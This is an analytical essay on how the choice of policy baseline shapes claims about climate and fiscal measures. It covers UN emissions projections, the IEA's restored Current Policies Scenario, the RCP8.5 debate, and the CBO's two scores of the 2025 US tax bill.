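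| Layer | Emissions in 2030 (million tonnes) | Change from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| With measures | 14,778 | −8.0% |
| With additional measures | 14,213 | −11.5% |
| Without measures | No total | – |

The planned measures would avoid 565 million tonnes in 2030, a little under 4% of the with-measures total. This estimate is probably too low, because 16 of the 30 countries had not reported an additional-measures projection. UNFCCC reused their with-measures figures, in effect assuming that their planned measures will do nothing, so the entire reduction comes from the other 14 countries.

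The UNFCCC did not add up the without-measures projections because few countries had produced them and their methods and assumptions varied too much. The official totals therefore include an estimate of the effect planned policies would have, but not of the effect adopted policies have had. The 8% fall since 2020 doesn't measure that effect either, because it compares two different years rather than the same year with and without the policies.

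Some countries judge their own success against a baseline. Of the 79 countries and blocs whose progress the UNFCCC examined, 28 had promised to keep emissions below a baseline or "business as usual" path that leaves out most or all climate measures. The UNFCCC had enough data to assess 19 of them, and all 19 were below their baseline. By contrast, 23 had promised a cut from the level of a past year, and seven of the 22 it could assess had moved further from their target. This doesn't prove that baseline targets are easier, because the countries that choose them may differ in other ways. But these baselines usually rise over time, so a country can increase its emissions and still count as making progress. Because all 19 countries passed, the results also give little indication of which governments are doing well.

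Costa Rica's 2019 report to the UN, which Wartmann and colleagues reproduce, uses "business as usual" for its path *with* existing measures. Comparing that path with the baselines in the UNFCCC's synthesis would mean comparing scenarios that share a name but assume different measures.

### The UN Environment Programme's no-policy baseline

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) avoids inconsistent starting years by choosing one for the whole world. Its annual *Emissions Gap Report* compares projected emissions with the levels needed to meet the Paris temperature goals. In the 2017 edition, *The emissions gap and its implications* (den Elzen, Höhne and colleagues, 2017) used a no-policy baseline, which assumes no new climate policies from 2005 onwards. This baseline is separate from the International Energy Agency's scenarios and the high-emissions pathway RCP8.5, which are the subject of a different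 dispute.

| Scenario | Median for 2030 (billion tonnes) | Range | Number of scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy after 2005 | 64.7 | 59.5–69.5 | 179 |
| Current policies | 58.9 | 57.6–60.7 | 4 |
| Unconditional pledges | 55.2 | 51.9–56.2 | 10 |

Based on the medians, policies adopted since 2005 would avoid 5.8 billion tonnes in 2030. Carrying out the unconditional pledges countries had made would avoid another 3.7 billion. These global figures correspond to the 15 and the 9 in the power-sector example, though a pledge is weaker than a planned measure because a government can make one without any plan for keeping it.

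The 5.8 is the difference between the median of 179 scenarios and the median of four others, and the ranges overlap, so it is much less certain than the three significant figures in each median suggest. Comparing the lowest no-policy figure with the highest current-policy figure would imply that climate policy had raised emissions by 1.2 billion tonnes, while the highest no-policy figure and the lowest current-policy figure give a saving of 11.9 billion. Using the same models for every layer would remove much of this spread, but the layers would then share any mistakes in those models. Den Elzen and colleagues had also updated the current-policy figure since the previous year's report but not the no-policy figure, which partly explains why the implied effect of policy changed.

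UNEP counts a policy as current if there has been a legislative decision, an executive order or an equivalent. Its treatment of the United States shows how much can depend on when a policy or pledge formally ends. The 2017 edition assumed that the US would fully carry out its pledge, because the government had not yet officially repealed it. By the 2026 edition, the US had withdrawn from the Paris Agreement. UNEP therefore replaced the US pledge with projections from current US policies, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). A reader who saw only the gap between the world's pledges and its policies could easily have taken this for progress, because the gap appeared to narrow, largely as a result of removing the US pledge.

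Changes of method can have a similar effect. The *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) lowered projected warming this century from 3.1°C to 2.8°C under current policies, and from 2.6–2.8°C to 2.3–2.5°C under full implementation of pledges. UNEP attributed 0.1°C of the improvement to updated methods and expected the US withdrawal to cancel another 0.1°C. It concluded that the new pledges had barely made a difference. UNEP could reach that conclusion only because it knew what had changed between editions. Under the Paris rules, countries "should" provide the same information about their own projections, but they are not required to.

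### How accurate the projections have been

The 2017 edition also projected median emissions for 2025 of 55.4 billion tonnes under current policies and 61.0 billion without any policy after 2005. Mail & Guardian gives UNEP's estimate of actual emissions in 2025 as 58.4 billion tonnes. That is 3 billion above the current-policy median and above the highest of the four current-policy projections, 56.8 billion.

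The no-policy figure of 61.0 billion tonnes for 2025 is a modelled estimate. If the world economy grew differently from what the modellers expected, the right figure would be different too. A critic of climate policy therefore cannot safely conclude that governments delivered less than half of the promised effect because emissions were only 2.6 billion tonnes below this baseline instead of 5.6 billion.

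Accounting differences may also explain part of the miss. Analysts add up different greenhouse gases by converting each into an equivalent amount of CO₂, and they revise the conversion factors from time to time. Den Elzen and colleagues report that one such revision raised the estimate of global emissions in 2014 by 3%, which would be well over a billion tonnes. They also cite a 2017 study by Grassi and others, which found that national reports and scientific studies differed by about 3 billion tonnes on emissions from land use. Until someone recalculates the 2025 figures and the current-policy projections on the same basis, the figures are weak evidence that the projections were too optimistic.

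Uncertainty about the economy matters even more in the longer run. Den Elzen and colleagues cite work by Joeri Rogelj and others, who varied six kinds of assumption behind the pledges and estimated 2030 emissions at 47 to 63 billion tonnes. Economic and population growth accounted for more than half of the uncertainty. The 16-billion-tonne range is nearly three times the 5.8-billion-tonne gap between the no-policy and current-policy medians, which is a strong argument for making sensitivity analysis compulsory.

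The reporting format makes it hard to check the accuracy of individual countries' projections. The paragraphs on projections don't require a government to compare its old projection with what happened. A reader who finds the old report still has to separate errors from the effects of later policy. If the invented country builds its wind farms and emits 36 million tonnes in 2030, that does not make its with-measures projection of 45 million wrong, because the projection did not include the wind farms. Judging the projection requires estimating what emissions would have been without them, which is another counterfactual. Developed countries already reported projections under older UN rules, so their record can be tested this way. Most developing countries have no such record, because they were not previously required to report projections.

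### Technical reviews and the second round

Completeness is easier to measure, and it was poor in the first round. UNFCCC had received 101 reports when it wrote its 2025 synthesis. Fifty-three countries and blocs gave a with-measures projection for 2030, and 24 of those were the EU and its member states. Thirty-three of the 53 also gave a projection with additional measures and 16 gave one without measures, so at most about one report in six contained all three. Many of these omissions were allowed, since developing countries could use their flexibility and two of the three projections are optional. Outside the projections, 20 of the 79 countries and blocs in the assessment of progress omitted the table summarising their progress or left it blank, and UNFCCC could not assess 11 at all.

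Teams of outside experts review the reports. They completed 50 reviews in 2024 and 2025, according to EnviroNews Nigeria, which describes the process as "facilitative" and meant to help countries improve their reporting. It is not an audit of whether the projections are right. Some requirements are also still unsettled. UNFCCC's *Report back on requests from the second BTR LRs meeting* (2026) records that in May 2026 the lead reviewers were discussing how to review some of the projections of individual EU states, because the EU and its members share a single pledge.

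Governments have to review the rules by 2028. *Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026), by the US climate policy think tank C2ES, recommends that they consider the "interpretative ambiguities" countries met in the first round of reporting, including those over policies and measures. A good start would be to agree on a common definition of "adopted" and require countries to list the policies in each layer.

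By the end of October 2026, 137 countries and blocs had submitted a first-round report, covering about 85% of global emissions, according to WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026).

Second-round reports are due by 31 December 2026, although the least developed countries and small island states can submit at their discretion. On 20 May, UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* listed inventories of past emissions but no full reports. Azerbaijan presented its full report at the UN climate conference in November, according to the news outlet Report (2026), but the article covers the emissions inventory and not the projections. The second round has therefore shown very little about projections so far. The full reports should be more informative, because countries will for the first time have an earlier report under these rules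 to compare with, and can list the measures they have dropped and the methods they have changed since.

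## The dispute over which energy path is business as usual

Energy analysts have been arguing since November 2025 about which of two paths in a single report should be called "business as usual". Countries reporting under the Paris rules at least use the same names for their layers.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body founded in 1974 to protect oil supplies, publishes the *World Energy Outlook* every autumn. Officials, energy companies and investors use the agency's figures for planning. The 2025 *Outlook* brought back the Current Policies Scenario, which the IEA had last published in 2019.

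### Three scenarios and their assumptions about technology

The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* describes the main scenarios of the 2025 edition. The Current Policies Scenario is based on policies and regulations already in place and uses cautious assumptions about how fast new energy technologies will spread. The Stated Policies Scenario also counts measures that governments have formally proposed but not yet adopted, as well as official strategy documents that show where policy is heading. It assumes lower barriers to new technology, but not that governments will meet their aspirational targets. The Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario sets out what would have to happen to reach that goal. The IEA says that none of these scenarios is a forecast.

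| | Current Policies | Stated Policies | Net Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of new technology | Cautious | Fewer barriers | Much faster |
| Electric share of new car sales | Levels off at about 40% after 2035 | Above 50% by 2035 | Rises much faster |
| Total energy demand to 2035 | Up 15% | Up 8% | Falls |
| Oil demand (barrels a day) | 113 million in 2050, still growing | Levels off at 102 million around 2030 | Falls quickly |
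| Warming | About 2.9°C by 2100 | About 2.5°C by 2100 | Peaks at about 1.65°C |

The world used about 100 million barrels of oil a day in 2024. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) puts warming under current policies at "almost 3 °C". Evans and Nam's *IEA* (2025), an analysis for the climate news site Carbon Brief, gives the more exact figure of 2.9°C.

On policy alone, the Current Policies Scenario is an existing-measures baseline and the Stated Policies Scenario is close to an additional-measures scenario. But they also assume different rates of technology adoption, so the 0.4°C difference between them is not due to the proposed policies alone.

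Suppose, with invented numbers, that oil demand in 2050 would be 110 million barrels a day with today's laws and slow technology, and 100 million with the proposed laws and faster technology. If today's laws with faster technology gave 103 million, the proposed laws would account for only 3 million of the 10 million difference. If they gave 108 million, the proposed laws would account for 8 million. Nobody can tell from the two published paths which is right. The IEA could estimate the split by running today's laws with the faster technology, although the two effects can't be fully separated, because subsidies and standards are part of what makes technology cheaper.

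The IEA's current-policies scenario assumes the world will add about 540 gigawatts of solar power a year until 2035, roughly the current rate. Bousso (2025), in *IEA's bullish oil outlook is a nod to Trump*, reports that electric cars reach 90% of sales in China and the European Union by 2035 but stay at around 15% in countries such as the United States and India. The modellers had to decide how much buyers and power grids would hold electric cars back, because no law caps their share at 15%. A different team could have assumed the same laws and projected much lower oil demand.

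### How the scenario came back

The IEA dropped the Current Policies Scenario in 2020 after campaigners said it had understated the growth of renewable energy, according to The Irish Times' *Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years* (2025). The agency wrote at the time that such a path was "difficult to imagine" in the circumstances. Its later reports pointed to an early peak in fossil-fuel use, and some US Republicans complained that this discouraged investment in oil and gas.

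In 2024 a US House committee pushed for the scenario's return. In July 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the IEA's modelling of a peak "total nonsense" and said that the United States would either reform the agency or withdraw its support. The United States pays 14% of the IEA's budget. The IEA denied acting under pressure, saying that the outlook had become more uncertain and that member governments had expressed interest in multiple scenarios.

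Evans and Nam present the scenario's return as a result of US pressure, and the timing makes the denial hard to accept in full. But the scenario could be useful whatever the motive. The Paris rules require developed countries to produce a projection based on existing measures, so it was arguably stranger for the IEA to go five years without one than to bring it back.

### The argument for current policies as the realistic path

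The fullest defence of the restored scenario comes from the National Center for Energy Analytics, a US research group. In *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts*, Atkinson and Sieminski call the scenario "a more realistic baseline". Atkinson used to run the IEA's oil division, and Sieminski headed the US government's energy statistics agency.

The best argument for treating current laws as business as usual is that governments often fail to carry out their energy plans, and that many are now cutting subsidies for electric cars or reconsidering bans on petrol engines. The IEA's own revisions support this. Because of policy changes, its stated policies scenario projects 30% less renewable capacity in the United States in 2035 than the previous year's edition did. The next election could always undo plans that haven't been adopted. However, governments can also repeal adopted laws, so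 a scenario that freezes today's laws isn't a worst case for climate policy.

Atkinson and Sieminski also cite the fossil fuel share of the world's primary energy, which was 87% in 2010, 81.5% in 2023 and 80.6% in 2024. They read this as evidence that new sources are adding to the old ones instead of replacing them. The share fell by about 0.4 percentage points a year from 2010 to 2023, then by 0.9 points in 2024. One year is too short to establish a trend, but these figures are odd evidence that little is changing. Atkinson and Sieminski do have a point about quantities, since oil, gas and coal use each reached a record in 2025 even as their share was shrinking.

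Some evidence supports their claim that forecasts of electric-car sales have been too optimistic. In 2025, the IEA lowered its projections for advanced economies, notably the United States. But Bousso notes that electric cars rose from 5% of new car sales worldwide in 2020 to 25% in 2025. He accepts that the end of subsidies has slowed US sales, but finds it hard to justify projecting that slowdown decades ahead while the cars keep getting cheaper.

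Atkinson and Sieminski think it is reasonable for the IEA not to call the scenario business as usual, because the phrase implies that governments will make no further policy changes. They defend the scenario on the narrower ground that widespread tightening of climate policy is politically unlikely. That could well be true, but it is a political forecast, and an energy model that assumes policies won't change provides no evidence for it.

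### The argument against it

Climate Analytics, a research institute, called the restored path a "zombie scenario" that ignores the momentum of clean energy. This criticism is about both policy and technology.

Evans and Nam list the planned policies that the scenario leaves out. In the scenario, Japan and South Korea don't carry out their latest electricity plans, EU countries miss their deadlines for closing coal plants, and Brazil, India and Turkey don't introduce their carbon-trading schemes as planned. Many governments also stop tightening efficiency rules for buildings, appliances and cars. Evans and Nam describe this as a world in which other countries follow President Trump in dismantling their plans. That seems too strong, because leaving a planned scheme out of a baseline is not a prediction that anyone will cancel it. But Fatih Birol, who heads the IEA, explained that existing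 policies "remain as they are for the next 25 years" with no new ones introduced, and governments are very unlikely to do that.

The technology objection is stronger. "Usual" could mean that the world keeps installing the same amount of solar power every year, or that the amount keeps growing. At a steady 540 gigawatts a year, the world would add 5,400 gigawatts in ten years. If annual additions grew by 10% a year, a hypothetical rate that sounds modest, the total would be about 9,500 gigawatts. Neither case involves a new law. The IEA made much the same point before the outlook came out, in an article that Evans and Nam quote. It wrote that in parts of the energy system, business as usual would mean "continuing the current process of change and, in some cases, accelerating it".

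Opponents of the restored scenario have applied the label to the path they prefer. Common Dreams' *WEO shows oil and coal still set to peak* (2025), a statement by the campaign group Oil Change International, repeatedly calls stated policies the IEA's "business-as-usual scenario". This use of the label isn't much better justified, because that path includes measures that no parliament has passed. The think tank Ember said that even stated policies should be "a floor [and] not a ceiling", because the scenario leaves out exponential growth in technology adoption.

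### What the agency's record supports

Campaigners had good reason to dislike the old Current Policies Scenario. The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra charted how the IEA's main scenarios repeatedly projected that annual solar installations would roughly level off, while actual installations kept rising. The restored scenario again assumes that they will level off. The oil projections have also moved towards the critics' position. The 2019 edition projected demand of about 121 million barrels a day in 2040 under current policies, whereas the 2025 edition projects only 113 million in 2050. Part of that drop is unrelated to climate policy, however. Atkinson and Sieminski point out that the pandemic lowered the starting point, which makes the old and new versions hard to compare.

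The Stated Policies Scenario has had the opposite problem in recent years. Evans and Nam trace how its projected peaks have moved, and the latest edition adds another data point.

| Edition | When fossil-fuel use peaks under stated policies |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Coal in structural decline; too soon to say for oil and gas |
| 2021 | Fossil fuels as a whole level off from the late 2020s |
| 2022 | Coal within a few years, gas by 2030, oil in the mid-2030s |
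| 2024 | Coal, oil and gas all before 2030 |
| 2025 | Coal at or near its peak, oil around 2030, gas by 2035 |
| 2026 | Coal and oil around 2030, then gas |

According to Atkinson and Sieminski, projected oil demand under stated policies rose between the 2024 and 2025 editions by 1.3 million barrels a day for 2035 and by nearly 4 million for 2050. Projected gas and coal demand in 2035 rose by 9% and 10%. An oil company that had treated the 2024 peak as a prediction would have planned for a smaller market than the IEA projected in 2025.

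These revisions aren't straightforward errors, because the scenario is supposed to change when governments change their plans. But this also means the IEA can attribute any missed projection to a change in policy. If oil demand is still growing in 2032, it can say that governments abandoned their stated policies, and if demand falls when the Current Policies Scenario projects that it won't, it can say that they adopted new ones. The solar record is better evidence, because installations beat the projections by far more than policy changes could easily explain. On balance, the record supports critics of the Current Policies Scenario on technology, and Atkinson and Sieminski on how readily governments retreat from their plans.

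### The 2026 edition

The IEA kept both scenarios in its 19 November 2026 edition, despite a war that had disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, found that the main scenarios had changed little since the previous year. Down To Earth's *COP31* gives August 2026 as the cut-off for current policies and reports that warming under the two scenarios is unchanged, at about 2.9°C and 2.5°C. Evans writes that the world is on course for "at least 2.4C".

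The paths are close on some measures. Electricity provides 28% of the world's final energy use in 2035 under current policies and 29% under stated policies. The paths separate later, with carbon dioxide emissions staying at about 38 billion tonnes a year until 2050 under current policies but falling to about 30 billion under stated policies, according to Révolution Énergétique's *Le monde ne se décarbone pas assez vite*.

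Both scenarios also assume that ships will be passing freely through the strait by the end of 2027, according to *IEA Refocuses on Energy Security After Years of Climate Change Nonsense*, by the Institute for Energy Research, a US group critical of climate policy. If the war drags on, both could be wrong about oil, even if they describe the world's energy laws well.

The edition also has an "Additional Response Case", in which governments react to the crisis by moving away from imported fuel more quickly. Khaleej Times' *Energy-security response to Iran war could cut oil demand by 4%* (2026) puts oil demand in this case at 97 million barrels a day in 2035 and 85 million in 2050, against just over 101 million in 2035 under stated policies. The lower figure for 2035 should discourage readers from treating current and stated policies as the top and bottom of a likely range, as they might have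 done with the 2025 edition.

### RCP8.5 and the worst case that became the usual one

Climate scientists had already had a version of this dispute. In the late 2000s, researchers picked four "representative concentration pathways" (RCPs) from the published scenarios to give climate modellers shared inputs, so that they could compare their results. The number in each name is the extra heating of the planet in 2100, in watts per square metre. RCP8.5, the highest, combined a large population, slow income growth, slow technical progress and heavy coal use, without any climate policy. It was near the 90th percentile of the no-policy baselines at the time. A path this extreme is useful to modellers because the effects of strong warming are easier to tell apart from natural variation.

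Researchers generally described the other three pathways as involving some climate policy. That left RCP8.5 as the only no-policy path, and many scientists and journalists began calling it "business as usual". They treated one high-end no-policy baseline as if it were the only one, and then treated it as a prediction.

In a 2020 comment in the journal *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected that RCP8.5 needs roughly a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, although coal use appeared to have stopped growing. Policies already in place were projected to lead to about 3°C of warming, while studies using RCP8.5 as business as usual commonly implied 4 to 5°C. They asked researchers to label the pathway as an unlikely worst case rather than abandon it, and to run more plausible scenarios alongside it.

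Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy replied the same year that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had matched RCP8.5 to within 1%. They added that RCP8.5 was also the best match up to 2050 when using the IEA's current-policy and stated-policy figures for energy. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match depended on land-use emissions, which were higher than RCP8.5 assumed and offset lower fossil-fuel emissions.

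Cumulative totals are a weak test of where emissions are going. Suppose two paths start at 40 billion tonnes a year, and one stays flat while the other grows by 2% a year. After ten years their totals differ by only about 12%, but after 40 years the growing path emits more than twice as much each year. Schwalm and colleagues had a stronger case for using RCP8.5 to study the next few decades, when the pathways are still close together, than to describe 2100. Another defence of RCP8.5 is that warming could release extra carbon from soils and permafrost, so concentrations might become very high even with lower human emissions. Hausfather and Peters accepted this possibility, which is a reason to keep studying extreme warming but not to call it business as usual.

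The scientists who designed the scenarios for the newest round of climate-model comparisons, CMIP7, have largely sided with Hausfather and Peters. They judged that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, have become implausible, citing cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent emissions. Their new high scenario has lower emissions than SSP5-8.5, even though it assumes that governments roll back existing climate policies. Their medium scenario roughly continues those policies.

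The phrase "have become" leaves open whether RCP8.5 was ever likely. If the world was heading there in 2011, policy and cheaper technology have since avoided more than a degree of warming. If RCP8.5 was always a high-end case, much of that apparent success comes from using too high a baseline. RCP8.5 was originally placed near the 90th percentile of published scenarios, which suggests that a large share of the credit given to policy and technology would be undeserved. But that percentile is not a probability, because modellers don't choose their scenarios at random.

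### How a scenario without a probability becomes a forecast

On 12 November, The Irish Times covered the 2025 outlook under the headline "Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years without global change of course", and Carbon Brief covered it under "Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030 – unless ‘stated policies’ are abandoned". Both headlines are conditional, and each is fair to the part of the outlook it describes. But The Irish Times treated carrying out the planned measures as a change of course, while Carbon Brief treated failing to carry them out as one. The IEA had not said which path it thought more likely, so each editor had to choose a default.

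Readers looked elsewhere for hints of a favoured scenario. The 2025 edition discusses current policies before stated policies and lists them first in its data tables, and Bousso concluded that the current-policies scenario "appears to be the base scenario". OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, claimed that the outlook had proved it right about oil demand, but Axios' *Influential study sees momentum ebbing on cutting global CO2 emissions* (2025) observed that current policies were only one scenario among several. Evans and Nam counted slightly more mentions of stated policies than of current policies, so readers could have found evidence for either.

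Some writers change a scenario's "would" to "will". Atkinson and Sieminski write that, without an unlikely tightening of climate policy, energy use in 2050 "will be 32% higher than in 2024", but don't mention that the figure also depends on the scenario's assumption that technology spreads slowly. In 2026 the IEA again stressed that its scenarios were not forecasts, as OilReview's *МЕА* (2026) reported. The Institute for Energy Research nonetheless called the authors "forecasters", and Révolution Énergétique called the results "prévisions", the French word for forecasts. Even Pielke (2026), who tells readers in *Watch Those Assumptions!* that scenarios are not predictions, goes on to describe the IEA's as a baseline for debating "where we appear to be headed".

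Companies that treat one energy path as certain aren't simply being careless. Atkinson and Sieminski calculate that oil and gas companies would need to invest an extra $750 billion in exploration over ten years if the current policies scenario proves roughly right, but only $300 billion under the stated policies scenario. A company can't plan for both, and without probabilities from the IEA, the easiest choice is to pick one.

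Birol says that the IEA assigns no probabilities and that "we just put the scenarios on the table". The agency has decent reasons for this. Assigning probabilities would mean estimating in public how likely its own member governments are to break their promises, and one of those governments has already threatened to leave. Splitting 100% between two exact paths would also be a mistake, because the real path will match neither. A range for oil demand in 2035, with a probability attached, would make more sense.

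The IEA could at least report how many of the unadopted measures in its 2020 Stated Policies Scenario had become law by 2025. Adoption doesn't guarantee that a measure works, but the figure would give readers a factual starting point for judging how far to trust the plans in the latest edition.

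## One US tax bill measured against two baselines

In June 2025 the US Senate had two official estimates of how one tax and spending bill would affect the federal deficit. Both came from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that estimates the cost of legislation for Congress. The bill would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years against one baseline and reduce them by about $0.5 trillion against the other. The Senate had to choose between the two, whereas the IEA could publish two energy paths and leave the choice to readers.

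### Current law and current policy

In 2017 Congress passed large tax cuts, but many of those for individuals were set to expire at the end of 2025. President Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill Act made them permanent. It also added new tax breaks, including for tips and overtime pay, and reduced spending on Medicaid, which pays for health care for people on low incomes. To estimate what the bill costs, an analyst first has to decide what would happen to the 2017 cuts without it.

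Under a current-law baseline, temporary tax cuts expire on the date written in the law. Taxes would go up in January 2026, so a bill that prevents the increase loses revenue. CBO has used this method by statute for 40 years, according to Roll Call's *Current policy debate dogs budget reconciliation efforts* (2025). Under a current-policy baseline, policies now in effect continue even if the law says they will end, according to *Parliamentarians Advise, Senators Decide* (2025) from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation. Extending the 2017 tax cuts then has no cost because it changes nothing relative to the baseline.

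Either baseline could be called an existing-measures baseline, because the tax cuts and their expiry date are parts of the same adopted law. The two baselines differ only in whether they keep the expiry date.

### How a cost became a saving

CBO (2025) published its current-policy estimate of the Senate's version on 28 June. It estimated that from 2025 to 2034 the bill would reduce spending by $1,336.2 billion and revenue by $828.6 billion, reducing deficits by $507.6 billion. The current-law estimate followed a day later, and Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025) gives its main totals.

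| Change over 2025–2034 | Against current law | Against current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −$4.5 trillion | −$0.8 trillion |
| Spending | −$1.2 trillion | −$1.3 trillion |
| Deficits | +$3.3 trillion | −$0.5 trillion |

The two results differ by about $3.8 trillion (3.3 + 0.5), roughly the cost of keeping the 2017 tax cuts. The staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, who supply CBO's revenue estimates, calculated the effect of extending 26 provisions of the 2017 law. For the current-policy estimate, CBO included this cost in the baseline instead of attributing it to the bill.

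Compared with letting the 2017 tax cuts expire, continuing them and doing nothing else would add about $3.8 trillion to deficits. The Senate's bill, which continues them, cuts some other taxes and reduces spending, would add about $3.3 trillion. Measured against a baseline in which the cuts continue, the same bill would reduce deficits by about $0.5 trillion. The government would have to borrow the same amount under either baseline. With interest included, the bill would add over $3.9 trillion to the debt, according to *CBO Score Shows Senate OBBBA Adds Over $3.9 Trillion to Debt* by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a group that campaigns for lower deficits.

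Even against current policy, CBO's table shows the bill adding $492 billion to deficits in the first five years and reducing them by $999 billion in the next five. The revenue loss falls from $813 billion in the first half to $16 billion in the second, as one would expect if many of the new tax breaks were temporary. So the estimate treats the old temporary tax cuts as permanent but lets the new ones expire. This is defensible, because a tax break that doesn't exist yet can't be current policy. But if a later Congress extends the new breaks too, much of the ten-year saving could disappear.

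The final version, which Trump signed on 4 July, is estimated to add $3.4 trillion to deficits against current law and save $366 billion against current policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits*. The gap is again about $3.8 trillion.

### What depended on the choice

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome opposition. A procedure called reconciliation lets certain budget bills pass with a simple majority, and the Republicans, who had 53 seats, were relying on it. Under the Byrd rule, each committee's part of a reconciliation bill must comply with the deficit target that Congress set for it, and the bill can't increase deficits beyond the years the budget covers, in this case after 2034. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, according to Brookings' *What are budget baselines*.

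Almost all the disputed money was in the Senate Finance Committee's part of the bill. CBO's director, Phillip Swagel (2025), reported the results of both tests under both baselines in *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance*, a letter to Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Budget Committee.

| Test for the Finance Committee's part | Current law | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Adds no more than $1.5 trillion by 2034 | Adds nearly $3.5 trillion | Saves $0.3 trillion |
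| Adds nothing after 2034 | Adds to deficits | Does not add to deficits |

Ballotpedia's *Budget resolutions proposed during the 2025 U.S. Congress reconciliation process* explains that the Senate's $1.5 trillion limit was for tax cuts beyond the renewal of the 2017 ones. Measured against current law, the limit was worth about 1.5 + 3.8, or $5.3 trillion, and the bill was well within it. This weakens Merkley's argument that $3.5 trillion was plainly more than the limit. The same budget plan gave the House's tax committee a limit of $4.5 trillion measured against current law, so the Senate's limit looked much tighter than the House's but was about $0.8 trillion looser.

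The choice of baseline decided the outcome of the test for the years after 2034. Permanent tax cuts lose revenue forever when measured against current law, so Republicans would have had to match them with permanent savings or let them expire again within ten years. Using a current-policy baseline let them make the 2017 cuts permanent without doing either.

### Who had the authority to choose

CBO had no say in which estimate counted. The Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985 sets out how the agency must build its own baseline, and House Budget Committee Democrats' *Current policy baseline explainer* treats this as a requirement to use current law. But the Byrd rule doesn't specify a baseline, as Manhattan Institute's *A Better Byrd Rule* points out, and the chair of the Budget Committee generally settles questions of budget arithmetic. In April 2025 Congress also passed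 a budget resolution that let the Senate Budget Committee's chairman, Republican Lindsey Graham, adjust the baseline for "current tax policy".

The Senate settled the matter on 30 June (Congressional Record, 2025). John Thune, the Republican majority leader, formally objected that his own party's text broke the Byrd rule. The presiding officer, also a Republican, rejected the objection. He cited section 312 of the Congressional Budget Act, under which the Budget Committee's estimates determine budget levels, and said he would find a violation only if the committee's chairman asserted one on its behalf. Merkley appealed, and the Senate upheld the ruling by 53 votes to 47. It had just rejected a similar appeal about deficits after 2034 by the same margin.

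Graham told senators that the parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, had said the baseline was up to him. Democrats had wanted to meet with her to argue that a current-policy baseline violated the Byrd rule. Republicans refused to take part, according to an unnamed person quoted in The Hill's *Democrats fail to overturn ruling*.

The senators who wanted the bill could choose the baseline themselves, whereas the Trump administration had to press the IEA from outside. This weakens the Byrd rule as a restraint on the majority, because the majority can decide how to measure its own compliance, but it doesn't make the senators' choice wrong.

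Some Republicans were uneasy about the change. In April Senator Bill Cassidy had compared it to opening Pandora's box, though he voted with his party on both appeals. In the House, David Schweikert's *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1* (2025) would have required a current-law estimate for the tax part of the bill, but it did not become law.

### Continuity against consistency

Supporters of the current-policy baseline compare the bill with the taxes people already pay. Thune told the Senate that the bill extended existing tax policy and prevented a tax increase of more than $4 trillion. If a family's tax rate is the same in 2026 as in 2025, it seems odd to tell them they got a tax cut. A current-law baseline can also be a poor forecast, because it projects revenue that the government won't collect if Congress keeps renewing a temporary tax cut.

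Mike Crapo, the Republican who chairs the Finance Committee, added that Congress's accounting treats taxes and spending differently, an argument reported by The Washington Stand, a conservative outlet. There is something to this. In CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026), the agency explained that its "current law" baseline departs from current law in several ways that Congress requires:

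- It continues most large spending programmes after they expire, which adds $1.8 trillion to projected spending over 2026–2035. Food assistance accounts for $1.1 trillion of this.
- It assumes that Social Security pensions and highway programmes will be paid in full even after their trust funds run out, which adds $1.7 trillion.
- It continues expiring excise taxes that pay into trust funds, such as fuel taxes, which adds $0.4 trillion to revenue.

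The net effect is $3.1 trillion in additional deficits (1.8 + 1.7 − 0.4), nearly as much as the cost of continuing the 2017 tax cuts. Anyone who insists that a baseline must follow the law's expiry dates therefore has to explain why food assistance is exempt. One answer is that the exceptions for spending and excise taxes are in a law that applies to every bill, whereas Graham made his adjustment for one bill that he supported.

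The argument for a current-law baseline is that it keeps the accounts consistent over time. Suppose Congress passes a tax cut that costs $100 billion a year for eight years and reports a cost of $800 billion. In the eighth year, it makes the cut permanent and uses a current-policy baseline to report a cost of zero. After another ten years, the government has lost $1.8 trillion in revenue, but official estimates have counted only $800 billion. A Congress that planned this from the start could pass a one-year tax cut, report a cost of $100 billion, and then make the cut permanent at a reported cost of zero.

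The two sides also argued about precedent. Graham cited a 2008 farm bill and a 2022 change for Head Start, a preschool programme. Thune cited the Obama administration's use of a current-policy baseline in 2012, when it wanted to keep some of George W. Bush's tax cuts. Merkley replied that the estimate for the 2012 bill had used current law and that nobody had ever used a current-policy baseline in reconciliation. The Hill's account supports him on reconciliation. The older cases show that current-policy baselines weren't new, but they are weak precedents for using one to satisfy the Byrd rule.

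The consistency argument seems stronger for a rule meant to restrain Congress. The continuity argument is better if the baseline is meant to predict what would happen without the bill, but the baseline then has to include a probability. CBO already does this for regulations that the administration has formally proposed. It typically includes 50% of a proposed regulation's estimated effect in the baseline, because the regulation might never take effect.

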